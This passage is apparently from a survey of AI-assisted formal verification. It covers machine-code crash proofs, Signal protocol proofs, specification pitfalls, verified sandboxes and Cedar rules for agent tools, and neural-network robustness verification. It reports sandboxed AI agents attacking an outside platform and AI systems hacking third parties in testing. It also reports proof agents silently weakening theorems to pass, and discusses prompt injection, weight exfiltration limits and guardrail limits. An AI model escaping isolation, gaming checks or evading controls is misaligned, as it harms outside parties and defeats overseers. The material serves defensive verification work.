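    image *img = decode(data, size);
    if (img != NULL) {
        assert(img->width > 0);
        free_image(img);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer runs this on millions of inputs and reports any crash, memory error or failed assertion. Anthropic and Theorem kept the entry points but replaced the sample of inputs with all possible inputs up to a size limit. Each theorem is roughly:

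For every input b shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally when it runs on b.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks.

The theorems are about machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they depend on a mathematical model of the machine. The researchers modelled a RISC-V processor running a Linux process with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Each program was *statically linked*, meaning that its file contained all the library code it needed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of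 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. Rocq's checker verified the proofs, though De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would want to read them.

A proof attempt gets stuck wherever the code has a real bug. Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is good evidence that proofs catch bugs that fuzzing misses, but weaker evidence that finding them required proofs, because models also find many bugs by reading code.

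The study also went beyond crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for that compression format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent of them, and the roughly 850 that differed all involved known edge cases. Python has no precise written definition, so a proof like this requires someone to describe CPython's behaviour first, and comparing results with the real CPython is a sensible way to test that description.

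### What the 239 theorems leave out

A theorem about an entry point covers only the code the entry point can reach, and it rules out wrong answers only if an assertion checks for them. In the example above, a decoder that returned the same blank picture for every file would satisfy the theorem, because the picture's width is greater than zero.

OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the risks that the proofs don't cover. Most people run this software with dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts. They also mostly use x86 or Arm processors and glibc, a larger standard C library than musl, the one in the study. The proofs are still indirect evidence about those versions, since a missing bounds check in the source code would usually cause a bug on every processor. They can't rule out a bug in code written specifically for x86, or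 one that an x86 compiler introduces.

Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem covers only the patched version, so it doesn't help people who still run the old one. Claude also failed on some targets, and the figure of 239 counts only successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets Claude couldn't prove, the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, and trusted components it had not previously released. Anthropic has invited outsiders to check them.

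### Proofs for x86 and Arm

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to formally verify x86 binaries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof that covers the execution of a small x86 program linked with glibc, from its launch by Linux until it exits. Zellic believes this is the first published proof of its kind. The project began in mid-September and uses frontier models guided by human experts.

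Leip illustrates the difficulty with `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, including four branches and one return. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps and 12 returns. Even a simple program runs this code, because glibc calls it during startup. Before it reaches the programmer's own code, a typical C program on x86 with glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as one on RISC-V with musl.

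The theorem assumes that the program runs on the exact processor of the development machine and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, though it limits what the program may do before then. Every run that gets past start-up must end in the specified way. This is far from verifying a large x86 application, but much of the work went into a model of the processor and general lemmas that later proofs can reuse.

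For Arm, Google DeepMind worked on verifying the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes specifications under human guidance and other agents then write proofs without supervision. Lean's checker has to accept each proof against the approved specification. The theorems include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in.

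Earlier work had proved such properties for the protocol's mathematical design. Chaudhuri and colleagues connected them to the machine code of unmodified library functions, where a small programming error can break them even if the design is sound. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs concern a test program that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages, not the whole library.

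Line counts are a poor measure of how much a project has proved, because AI-written proofs can be very repetitive. Counts can also differ for the same project. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million lines of proof in its summary, but the technical report gives about 6.5 million. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines in the study with Theorem, more than five times OpenNET's figure.

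Microsoft instead verifies the source code of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind many of its products. Its engineers are rewriting the library in Rust, and the tool Aeneas translates the safe parts of Rust into Lean definitions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the step from a standard to a program needs proof because the standard describes a clean algorithm, while the code that ships is full of bit manipulation and special instructions for particular processors. This approach requires trusting Aeneas and the Rust compiler, which a proof about machine code wouldn't, but it lets engineers write ordinary Rust and keep optimising it while the proofs adapt. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, claims in slides from Lean (2026) that "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

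### Cheaper proofs and more bugs

Verifying a program makes economic sense when the proof costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. AI has changed both the cost and the likely harm. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the functional correctness proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, while the Signal proofs took four weeks. The two proofs cover different properties, and the second also needed a great deal of computing, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how much easier proofs have become.

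Bugs have meanwhile become more dangerous, because AI can find and exploit them easily. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had already passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Defenders have to patch each one before attackers using the same AI tools exploit it. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* presents proving a system correct as the last patch the system will need.

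When software keeps changing, its proofs need maintenance. A theorem about machine code applies to one exact file, and recompiling the program with a newer compiler can change thousands of instructions. Someone then has to repair the proof and check it again. This may take little effort if an AI agent does the repair, but the work recurs, which favours small components that many people use and few people modify.

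Martin Kleppmann forecast in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that hallucinations in a proof do no harm, because the proof checker rejects them, and that people would want proofs of AI-written code so that they didn't have to review it all. By November 2026, Keles thought it hard to deny that this had happened. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) points to a sharp rise in searches for formal verification over two years. He attributes the excitement mainly to AI coding, which leaves programmers understanding their own programs less well.

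Kleppmann was right about the cost of proofs and about engineers' interest in them. Everyday practice has changed less, and most new software still ships with tests alone. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the size of large projects and organisations' reluctance to change may remain obstacles for some time, even with cheaper proofs. The paper suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, each with a plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. It describes programs of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet.

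### A correct proof of the wrong statement

All of these projects had an existing description of what the software should do. The theorems for the 123 libraries came from fuzz tests, those for zlib and SymCrypt came from published standards, and cryptographers had spent years defining what makes a messaging protocol secure.

Sometimes the old program can serve as the specification of the new one. Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an AI agent from Harmonic proved that a faster version of a C library for large numbers was equivalent to the original. Theorem's earlier project lf-lean used the same idea for translation. AI systems translated the 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved that 97 per cent of the translations matched the originals. A single definition of a correct translation covered every statement, so nobody had to write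 a separate specification for each.

Most software has no such reference. Its users know roughly what they want, and the programmers fill in the rest. Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term *intent formalization* for turning informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check. He sees it as the central problem for AI-written code and argues that the right amount of formality depends on the use. One program may need only a few tests that settle likely misunderstandings, while another needs a full specification and a proof. Anthropic's experiment with known logic bugs suggested that working out the rules is hard for models too.

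*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responds to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked a model to formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real and the method useful, but they object to treating such a run as proof that the code is correct.

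The first difficulty is that the model of a program may not match the program. When an AI translates code into Lean, the result is the AI's interpretation of the code, and it may omit an error case. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to specify how the database etcd implements Raft, an algorithm that keeps several servers consistent. Claude produced more or less the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, specifications written by frontier models scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real system. Proofs about machine code avoid this risk for the program itself, because they start from the file that runs, but they still need an accurate model of the processor and operating system.

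The second difficulty is that the specification may not express what people want, so a theorem can be true but useless. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order. A theorem about bank transfers applies to no transfer if its precondition requires the account to be both open and closed. The invariant "no two users ever edit the file at once" is easy to prove about a model in which the second user can never log in.

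Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked an AI system called Kimina to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Kimina wrote a theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and Lean will accept a proof of it. The researchers found silent changes of this kind in every specially trained system they tested. The systems that were best at formalising correct statements made the most such changes.

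The search that makes AI good at proofs also makes these loopholes more likely to matter. An agent that tries thousands of approaches, and is rewarded when one passes, may find that weakening a theorem is easier than proving it. People can prevent this by locking the theorem in advance. Axiom, a cryptography company unrelated to the mathematics company of the same name, used Lean's comparator tool to stop its agents from altering theorems about hash-function circuits. For the same purpose, DeepMind kept the approved specification separate from the agents that write proofs. These measures don't help if the approved theorem was already too weak.

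Runtime Verification, where Tolmach and Klaus work, sells verification services, so it benefits if people believe that specifications need experts. But the independent benchmarks it cites also support that view. In one, an AI agent got 89.5 per cent of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original.

### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. Lahiri and colleagues propose checking whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Suppose a sorting specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 2, it accepts the right answer, 1, 2, 3. But if a tester changes one number to get 1, 2, 2, the specification accepts that too, so it is too weak. It should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number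 of times. A specification that required every number to be larger than the one before would be too strong, because it would reject the right answer for any list with a repeated number.

A different check catches empty theorems. Before proving anything, the tester looks for at least one case that meets all the preconditions, or uses the prover to try to derive a contradiction from them. For Kimina's theorem, the contradiction is easy to find, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is already 9. To find requirements that a specification leaves out, testers can use Fonseca and Zhang's tool, which makes random changes to verified code.

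Old bugs can also be used to test whether a specification is strong enough. Schock reports that DeepMind made a separate copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. So the specification was strong enough to rule out at least these two real mistakes, though two is a small sample.

Engineers can test whether a model matches the program by running both on the same inputs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Agents compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the work. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, covering about 16 per cent of CPython. The project produced 418 bug reports, including about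 55 on ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Comparing outputs can still miss differences that appear only on rare inputs, where bugs also tend to survive.

A second model used as the reviewer can miss errors because different models often make the same mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Verus in which models left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Other models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

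Human reviewers have less to read than they used to, but it can still be a lot. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, which is 0.4 per cent of the length of the proofs but three times as long as the C code of seL4. Some of those lines describe the Arm processor, and later projects can reuse them and test them against real chips. Reviewers of the part about Signal must understand both cryptography and Lean, and few people do.

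## Verifying the software that runs and confines AI models

A trained model is a file of numbers. Ordinary programs load it, do its arithmetic and pass on its output, and engineers can specify and verify those programs much like any others. When a language model works as an agent, at least five layers of software are involved:

| Layer | What it does | Property worth proving |
|---|---|---|
| Model compiler | Turns a description of the network into fast code | The fast code computes the same function |
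| Numerical routines | Multiply and add on the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU | Results stay within a stated distance of the exact ones |
| Inference server | Receives requests, groups them and returns answers | No request can take over the server or reach another user's data |
| Hypervisor or sandbox | Separates the model's programs from the rest of the machine | Programs inside can read and change only what they have been given |
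| Authorisation rules | Decide which tools an agent may call | The rules never allow a forbidden call |

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The question was largely theoretical when proofs took so much work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that for six decades verification was practical for little besides a compiler, a microkernel or a landmark theorem. In the project it describes, one person directed a group of AI models that made 2,087 sets of changes in 37 days, and no incorrect proof was accepted. The errors were in the theorem statements and the design, which that person still had to review.

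### Model compilers

A model compiler rewrites a network's calculation before it generates code. For example, it may replace A × C + B × C with (A + B) × C, which needs one matrix multiplication instead of two. Compilers apply hundreds of such rules, and a rule that works for most arrays can fail for arrays with unusual shapes.

Verifying a model compiler means proving that its translation preserves behaviour, as CompCert's developers did for C. TensorRight, a research tool from 2025, proves individual rewrite rules correct for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions. It calculates how many dimensions it must check for the result to hold in general, then passes those cases to an SMT solver. Its developers used it to prove 115 of 175 rules taken from XLA, Google's model compiler. These proofs don't cover the code that applies the rules or the machine code the compiler produces. Researchers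 have also built a compiler verified in Rocq that covers more of the process, but only for a small, much simpler language of array calculations.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-integers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only every second whole number. The computer therefore rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 back to 10¹⁶, and the result of a sum depends on its order:

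(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

An accelerator splits long sums among many units that work in parallel. The split can depend on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a model set to always pick the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the routines to add in the same order regardless of the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

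So before proving that a fast routine is equivalent to a simple one, engineers have to decide what "equivalent" means. They could require identical bits, which makes testing easy but rules out most of the reordering that makes the routine fast. They could instead require only that the two routines agree in exact arithmetic, but then the two sums above would count as equivalent even though one of them gives the wrong answer on a computer.

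A third option is to prove a limit on the error. For a sum of *n* numbers, added in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. In the example the limit is about 4.4, so 0 and 1 are both acceptable. The limit is loose because the two huge numbers cancel. For 1,000 positive numbers it is about one part in 10¹³ of the total. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format with u = 2⁻⁸, and a sum of 1,000 positive numbers in that format could have an error limit of almost four times the total, which is useless. Accelerators therefore usually add in 32 bits, where the limit is about 0.006 per cent.

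Even a tight limit on error doesn't guarantee the same text. If each word's score can be wrong by up to ε, two versions of a routine are certain to pick the same word only when the highest score exceeds the next by more than 2ε. When the gap is smaller, they may pick different words, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ too.

LAProof, a Rocq library from 2023, contains proofs of error limits for matrix multiplication and other basic operations, and its developers connected these proofs to a working C routine that runs on an ordinary processor. Proving such limits for accelerators is harder because manufacturers don't fully document how their matrix units round and add. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses Lean to search for better algorithms for running models, notes that a proof can describe the GPU's structure at several levels of detail or leave it implicit.

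### Inference servers

An inference server takes input from strangers, so it needs the same protection as any other program on the internet. Last Week in AI Security's *Week of June 1 2026* (2026) lists two recent critical flaws that affected vLLM, a widely used server. One let attackers take over the machine with a malicious video, and the other, in a web component that vLLM relies on, let them bypass authentication. A proof of the kind Anthropic and Theorem produced for 123 libraries could rule out many memory errors in the code that reads videos. A proof about authentication would need a specification of what each user is allowed to do.

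Engineers have started with the parts that already have a specification. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, funded by the research organisation RAND, to verify with the help of AI about 1,200 lines of Linux code that implement the handshake of WireGuard, which encrypts traffic between machines. The aim is to prove that the deployed code is memory-safe and follows the published protocol.

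Some proofs concern the answers themselves. To save time, a server can let a small draft model propose the next word and have the large model check it. Suppose the large model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for the proposed word, the server accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it chooses among the words the draft model underrated, in proportion to p − q. Here A appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. B appears when the draft model proposes it (0.2) and when the server rejects A (another 0.2), which makes 0.4. In general, each word appears with probability

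min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p

so the shortcut doesn't change the large model's distribution at all, apart from rounding. *AutoAssumption* gives exact sampling as an example of what a proof about this software can cover, along with memory use. The quality of the answers depends on statistics of the training data that nobody fully understands, so only benchmarks can measure it.

Customers may also want evidence that a provider ran the model they paid for. Cryptography can prove this for a single answer, but the proof takes a great deal of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking samples instead. The provider records the intermediate results and publishes a short code that commits it to all of them, then reveals only the entries along randomly chosen paths. This cut the time to produce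 the evidence from minutes to milliseconds for an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, but sampling gives less certainty than a full proof. If a provider falsified a tenth of the steps, 50 independent random checks would miss this only 0.5 per cent of the time, but they would almost always miss one false step in a million. A checker whose hardware differs from the provider's also has to decide how large a rounding difference to accept.

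### Sandboxes and hypervisors

Isolation has the strongest proofs, because it doesn't depend on what the isolated program does. The integrity and confidentiality proofs for seL4 apply to any program, including one that a model controls. In 2021 researchers at Columbia University moved the critical part of KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, into a core of fewer than 4,000 lines of code. They proved that this core protects virtual machines' data even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux. Amazon announced in December 2025 that its newest Arm servers would use a formally verified component to keep customers' workloads apart.

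AI servers are harder to isolate than most servers. The seL4 proofs assume that any device that can write directly to memory behaves properly. Accelerators can write directly to memory, and they have large drivers and their own internal software. Engineers can restrict an accelerator with hardware that checks each memory address it uses, but then they have to trust or verify the code that sets up those checks.

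RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes designing a data centre around isolation to protect models from the most capable foreign governments. The design would divide the system into strict partitions, connect them with formally verified protocols, and use *data diodes*, which let data through in only one direction. RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technology, and recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the design suits national security and emergency response better than a public chatbot.

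A proof about a sandbox is useful only if it covers the configuration that operators actually use. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another and attacked an outside platform, according to an August report by the evaluator METR. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that one of its systems had hacked third parties during testing. Verified isolation can rule out such an attack only if someone has listed every connection between the agents and the outside and proved that the list is complete.

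### Cedar and the tools an agent may call

Many agents need some access to the outside. A customer-service agent may have to look up orders and give refunds, so its operator needs rules about which calls to allow. Cedar, a language that Amazon released as open source in 2023, is designed for such rules. Each request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context with further facts. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. For example:

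```
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.disputed };
```

Suppose the operator wants to be sure that the agent can never refund more than 500 dollars at once. An analyser translates the rules into a formula and asks an SMT solver for a request that satisfies

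(some permit rule matches) ∧ ¬(some forbid rule matches) ∧ (action = refund) ∧ (amount > 500)

There is none, so the property holds for every possible request. Now suppose a colleague wants the agent to be able to look up European orders and adds this rule:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"support", action, resource)
when { resource.region == "EU" };
```

The rule doesn't specify an action, so it permits every action. The solver finds a counterexample, such as a refund of 501 dollars on an undisputed European order. The analyser can also compare the old and new rules by looking for a request that only the new ones allow.

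Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Cedar has no loops or recursion. Its designers left them out so that every rule finishes and a solver can, in principle, answer every such question exactly. They also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a matching `forbid` rule always overrides any rule that permits the request. Customers run a version written in Rust for speed, which the developers compare with the model on millions of generated requests. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had exposed four bugs in the part that checks rules for mistakes, and testing had exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

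In December 2025, Amazon announced a way to use Cedar with agents. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against Cedar rules before passing it on. The check happens outside the model, so a malicious instruction hidden in a web page may change what the agent asks for but not what the rules permit. Operators can write a rule in English and have a model translate it into Cedar, but they must then check that the translation matches what they meant. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Byron Cook of Amazon and Kathleen Fisher of RAND discuss automated reasoning for policy checks and future guardrails on agents.

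The software that runs the agent also needs checking. Boris Cherny's model found 16 sets of bugs in Anthropic's Agent SDK, which developers use to build agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that some were race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. A race between checking a call and carrying it out could make a correct rule useless.

Cedar also evaluates each request separately. An agent limited to 500 dollars per refund can give two 500-dollar refunds on the same order, unless another program keeps a running total and adds it to each request's context. If the agent supplies a fact that a rule relies on, such as the customer's identity, the rule is only as reliable as the agent.

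### What passes through a permitted channel

Boundaries for AI are useful because engineers can specify them without describing the model. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods can provide guaranteed boundaries because the methods are deterministic and modern AI is not. Randomness isn't the main problem, though, since a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would be just as hard to specify.

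The essay *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that because a proof covers attacks nobody has thought of, it may be the strongest protection against a superintelligent system whose plans people can't foresee. The essay adds that this works only if the specification excludes the bad behaviour, which is hard to ensure for a system that talks to people.

If a model's weights take up a terabyte and a verified component limits the model's output to 10 kilobytes a second, sending out all the weights would take at least 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, however the model encoded them. But the same component would let through a password, a false medical claim or a program with a hidden flaw within a second. Data diodes and Cedar rules also can't separate good answers from harmful ones.

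Operators can add filters that judge content, but those filters are often learned models themselves. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof about the limits of AI guardrails that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning. It concluded that operators should keep monitoring and updating their defences. The NIST proof doesn't weaken a proof that a program has no network connection, because that property doesn't depend on the meaning of any text.

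Outside services also limit what verification can guarantee. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, points out that modern programs are parts of systems spread across organisations that don't share their code, so a perfect proof of the whole system would require dangerous simplifications. An AI agent that books a flight depends on the airline's software, which the agent's operator can't inspect. The operator can prove which requests leave its own machines, but can only assume what the airline does with them.

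People who work on AI safety disagree about how much verifying this software helps. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it can't replace work on the safety of models, because explicit programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* considers proofs about the learned component a nonstarter and favours hardening the infrastructure instead, as one imperfect layer of defence among several. These positions are compatible. A verified sandbox makes it much harder for a model to seize resources it was never given, but it can't prevent an engineer from copying the model's code out and running it elsewhere.

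## Proving properties of neural networks

A trained network is a mathematical function, so researchers can prove some things about it directly instead of treating it as a black box, as they do in proofs about a sandbox. Nearly all proofs about networks have the same form: for every input in a region X, the network's output lies in a set Y. This is a Hoare triple, with X as the precondition and Y as the postcondition.

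The property that researchers have studied most is *local robustness*. Suppose a network gives an image a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Write s(j, x) for the score of label j on image x, and let c be the label that the network picks for a particular image a. The network is locally robust at a, with radius ε, if

s(c, x) > s(j, x) for every other label j and every image x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

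where xᵢ and aᵢ are the individual colour values of the two images. With ε = 1/255, each value can move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The property matters because attackers can often change a network's answer with alterations that people don't notice.

A proof of local robustness covers only one image and those close to it, so each image needs its own proof. The definition also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels a stop sign image and every image close to it as a speed limit sign is locally robust at that image. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which they have proved robustness.

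### A network with two neurons

Most of these proofs concern networks built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two such neurons,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. The network calculates the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1. A verifier has to establish this without recognising the function.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network, as an abstract interpreter does with a program. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLUs lie in [0, 1], and their sum y lies in [0, 2]. The bound y ≤ 2 is true but too loose, because the intervals don't record that the two neurons can't both be positive.

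Splitting the region at x = 0 solves this. If x is in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The same argument works for the other half, so y ≤ 1 for every input. This method is called *branch and bound*. The verifier calculates a bound for the whole region and, if that is too loose, splits the region and tries again on each piece. It stops when it has proved the property on every piece or found an input that violates it.

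*Linear relaxation* gets tighter bounds before any splitting by using sloping lines instead of constants. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is never above the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In this example, the bounds are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1. CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, works backward from a network's output layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with lines until the bound depends only on the input.

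The lines are not always good enough. Take w = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − ½) on the same region, which has a true maximum of ½. The minus sign means that the verifier needs a lower bound on the second ReLU. It can use any line α(x − ½) with α between 0 and 1. The best choice is α = ¼, which gives

w ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − ½)/2 = ¾

No other slope gives a tighter bound, so the verifier has to split on the sign of x. If x is negative, both ReLUs are zero, so w = 0. If x is positive, the first ReLU equals x, and α = ½ gives w ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½.

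The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It searches for good slopes (the α in its name), includes the splits when it calculates the bounds (the β), and processes many pieces in parallel on a GPU. Splitting can still produce too many cases to check one by one, because each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number. With 300 such ReLUs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, so verifiers depend on bounds that settle most of them together.

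### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The best-known test case is a set of 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property to check is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

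*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a neuron's input and output temporarily break the ReLU rule and corrects the violations as it goes. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when it has to.

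The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have since settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved that the network satisfied the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

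The slides *Neural network verification by abstract interpretation* cite Katz and colleagues' result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is this hard because a network can encode a logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 0 when the clause "a or not b or c" is true and 1 when it is false. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron for each clause, plus others that penalise inputs between 0 and 1. The total is positive for every input exactly when no assignment makes the whole formula true. A method that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time could therefore determine in polynomial time whether any given formula can be satisfied, which would prove that P = NP.

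Engineers can't infer from this how hard a particular useful network is to verify. VNN-COMP includes 100 encoded puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more neurons that can be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

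### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Changes to the input | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
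| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to all pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | Up to 1/255 in every colour value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording | 418 | 662 | 0 |

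The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Part of the reason is that the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify. The size of the input region also matters, because changing one pixel of a photograph leaves most of the calculation unchanged.

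The runner-up, vibecheck, scored 97 per cent as many points as the winner. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, and it gave no incorrect answers in the main track. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One had 955 such cases, many caused by a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

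Mistaken proofs are harder to detect than mistaken counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. The judges accepted this result because nobody had a counterexample. But the designers had filtered out nearly all images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about its result. Another benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, and even α,β-CROWN got one of its 60 answers there wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

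### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. In a simpler network, a layer multiplies its input only by fixed weights. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Two flat upper bounds on their product are

q × k ≤ 1 + q − k and q × k ≤ 1 − q + k

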